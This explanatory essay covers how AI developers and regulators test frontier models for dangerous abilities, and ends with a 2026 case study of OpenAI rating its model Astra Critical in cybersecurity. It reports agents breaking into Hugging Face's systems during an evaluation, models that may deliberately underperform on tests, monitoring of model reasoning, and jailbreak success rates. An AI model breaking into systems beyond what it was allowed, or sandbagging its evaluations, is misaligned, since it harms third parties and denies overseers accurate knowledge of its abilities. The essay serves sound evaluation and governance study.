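OpenAI ties its tests to releases instead of to a fixed amount of compute. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it tests every frontier model before release. It also tests any agent that substantially extends what AI can do, even one for internal use. It tests an existing model again if it significantly changes how people can use that model, for example by allowing them to fine-tune it. If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI will choose a version to test during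 development.

OpenAI's framework has the most detailed rules on elicitation. Testers should estimate what an attacker could get from the model, using its most capable settings, the best harness available and a version that hardly ever refuses for safety reasons. If OpenAI plans to publish the parameters, testers should also fine-tune the model. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's ability and promises to reassess its tests as techniques improve. If a model might be deliberately underperforming, testers must find a way around this or assume a cautious upper limit on its ability.

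OpenAI combines two kinds of test. Automated tests run on every covered model, with scores set in advance that indicate the model may have crossed a threshold. "Deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts, provide further evidence. Running the automated tests first saves money, but if a model stays below the set scores, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group may decide that no further tests are necessary. If the automated tests used a poor harness, the investigation could therefore end before any expert tried a better one.

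Early-warning tests are still central at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind (2025) added a more detailed process for identifying risks, analysing a model's abilities and deciding explicitly whether the risk is acceptable. The company also applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level, which leaves a margin for small errors in the tests. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, added another kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, in certain domains. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the addition as an improvement but criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement, with little external accountability.

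### The European Code of Practice

These policies are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can use a Code of Practice, published in 2025, to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter covers both surprise and incomplete testing. Between full assessments, developers run lighter tests at points they set in advance, based on measures such as time or training compute. In full assessments, they must draw out as much of a model's ability as realistic attackers could, and reduce the risk that the model is underperforming on purpose. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin for abilities the tests may have failed to draw out.

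The Code lets developers choose the size of the margin. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its May 2026 public summary of how it follows the Code, gives no figure either. But it describes how OpenAI has sometimes left a margin by treating a model as having crossed a threshold because the company could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

OpenAI also warns in this document that some tests can only rule out an ability. Suppose any model able to attack a hospital's network can also solve a set of practice exercises. A model that fails the exercises despite good elicitation probably cannot carry out the attack, but a model that solves them all may still be unable to, because the real attack is harder.

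### Separating real failures from spurious ones

A rule that tells testers to elicit a model's abilities "well" leaves them to decide when they have done enough. METR's 2024 guidelines for capability elicitation offer a way to check. Testers first improve the prompts, tools and harness on a set of practice tasks. They then run the model on different tasks, so that they don't mistake higher scores from a prompt tailored to particular questions for general ability.

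Next, testers read the failed attempts and look for *spurious* failures, meaning those that a moderate amount of further work would probably fix, such as refusals or badly formatted tool commands. They can fix the cause and run the task again, or allow for the failure when they interpret the score.

Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, and testers find nine refusals and six formatting errors among the 60 failures. If they cannot fix these, they might count all 15 as potential successes and use 55% as a cautious estimate. That could be too high, since the model might have failed some of the 15 anyway. It could also be too low, because testers can recognise a refusal but may not realise that the model would have solved ten more tasks if the work had been organised differently.

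### When OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level

OpenAI had to decide under this kind of uncertainty in August 2026. Its framework has two levels for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions without a person guiding it:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems.
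- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached this level. It had only a few days of test results and some expert assessments, but it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It also began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions in all the software that let it act as an agent.

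A company might have good reason to take precautions before it is sure that a model is Critical. Suppose the precautions cost $1 million, and going without them would cost $50 million on average if the model is Critical. If the precautions work, they are worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is Critical exceeds 2%. "Cannot rule out" is a reasonable trigger for precautions when the two costs are that far apart, although it would be a poor description of what the model can do.

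In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its precautionary monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. Many training and testing jobs for Astra were still on hold at the time. OpenAI had also stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks, mainly in response to a separate incident in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

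By 1 September, OpenAI had stronger evidence, described in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen these flaws in its training text, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

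Experts then tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system. It built one attack that escaped the browser's protections when someone opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. OpenAI rated the model Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating, and released it two days later with its most advanced cybersecurity abilities restricted.

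The published evidence does not quite match the definition. It covers a browser, its JavaScript software and an operating system, while the first condition refers to "many" critical systems and flaws of all severity levels. OpenAI also did not publish how much the experts guided Astra. The company may have had more evidence than it released, and if it was wrong to call the model Critical, overestimating the risk was a safer mistake than underestimating it.

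It is harder to judge whether OpenAI followed its own rule on halting development. Under the 2025 framework, it must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It allowed work that met its new controls to continue, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the classification. OpenAI considers the new safeguards sufficient, but it had not set out a Critical standard in the framework beforehand, so outsiders could not compare the safeguards with one.

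### Objections to testing this hard

Strong elicitation takes money, computing power and experts' time, so a company that spends heavily on one test may have less left for others. Anthropic faced this trade-off with its three-month schedule. Evaluators can save resources by using less resource-intensive tests to decide where to look more closely, as OpenAI does, provided those tests are good enough to detect a problem.

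Strong tests can also be dangerous. Testers find out what an attacker could do by giving a model tools and removing some of the safeguards that ordinary users would face. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have stopped them. OpenAI's response is to isolate the test environment and monitor the model, which further raises the cost of testing. It also planned to recommend security controls to outside organisations that run high-risk tests.

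Another complaint is that such results exaggerate what ordinary people can do with a model. OpenAI's published cybersecurity results for Astra came from a version with special access, and the standard version refuses many of the same requests. Evaluators reply that they are estimating what a determined attacker could achieve, and that they should measure the safeguards separately. OpenAI used to repeat its ability tests on the version with safeguards, but stopped because it considered the approach flawed. A low score on that version may show only that the tester did not find a way past the refusals.

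In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick models into helping with forbidden cybersecurity requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have about a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). Other safeguards, including misuse-detection software, might still stop the attacker. An ordinary user who asks only once would get much less from the same model.

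Overestimating the danger also has drawbacks for users. OpenAI expected its safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work at first, including efforts to find and fix security flaws. It planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced abilities, then extend access to more defenders.
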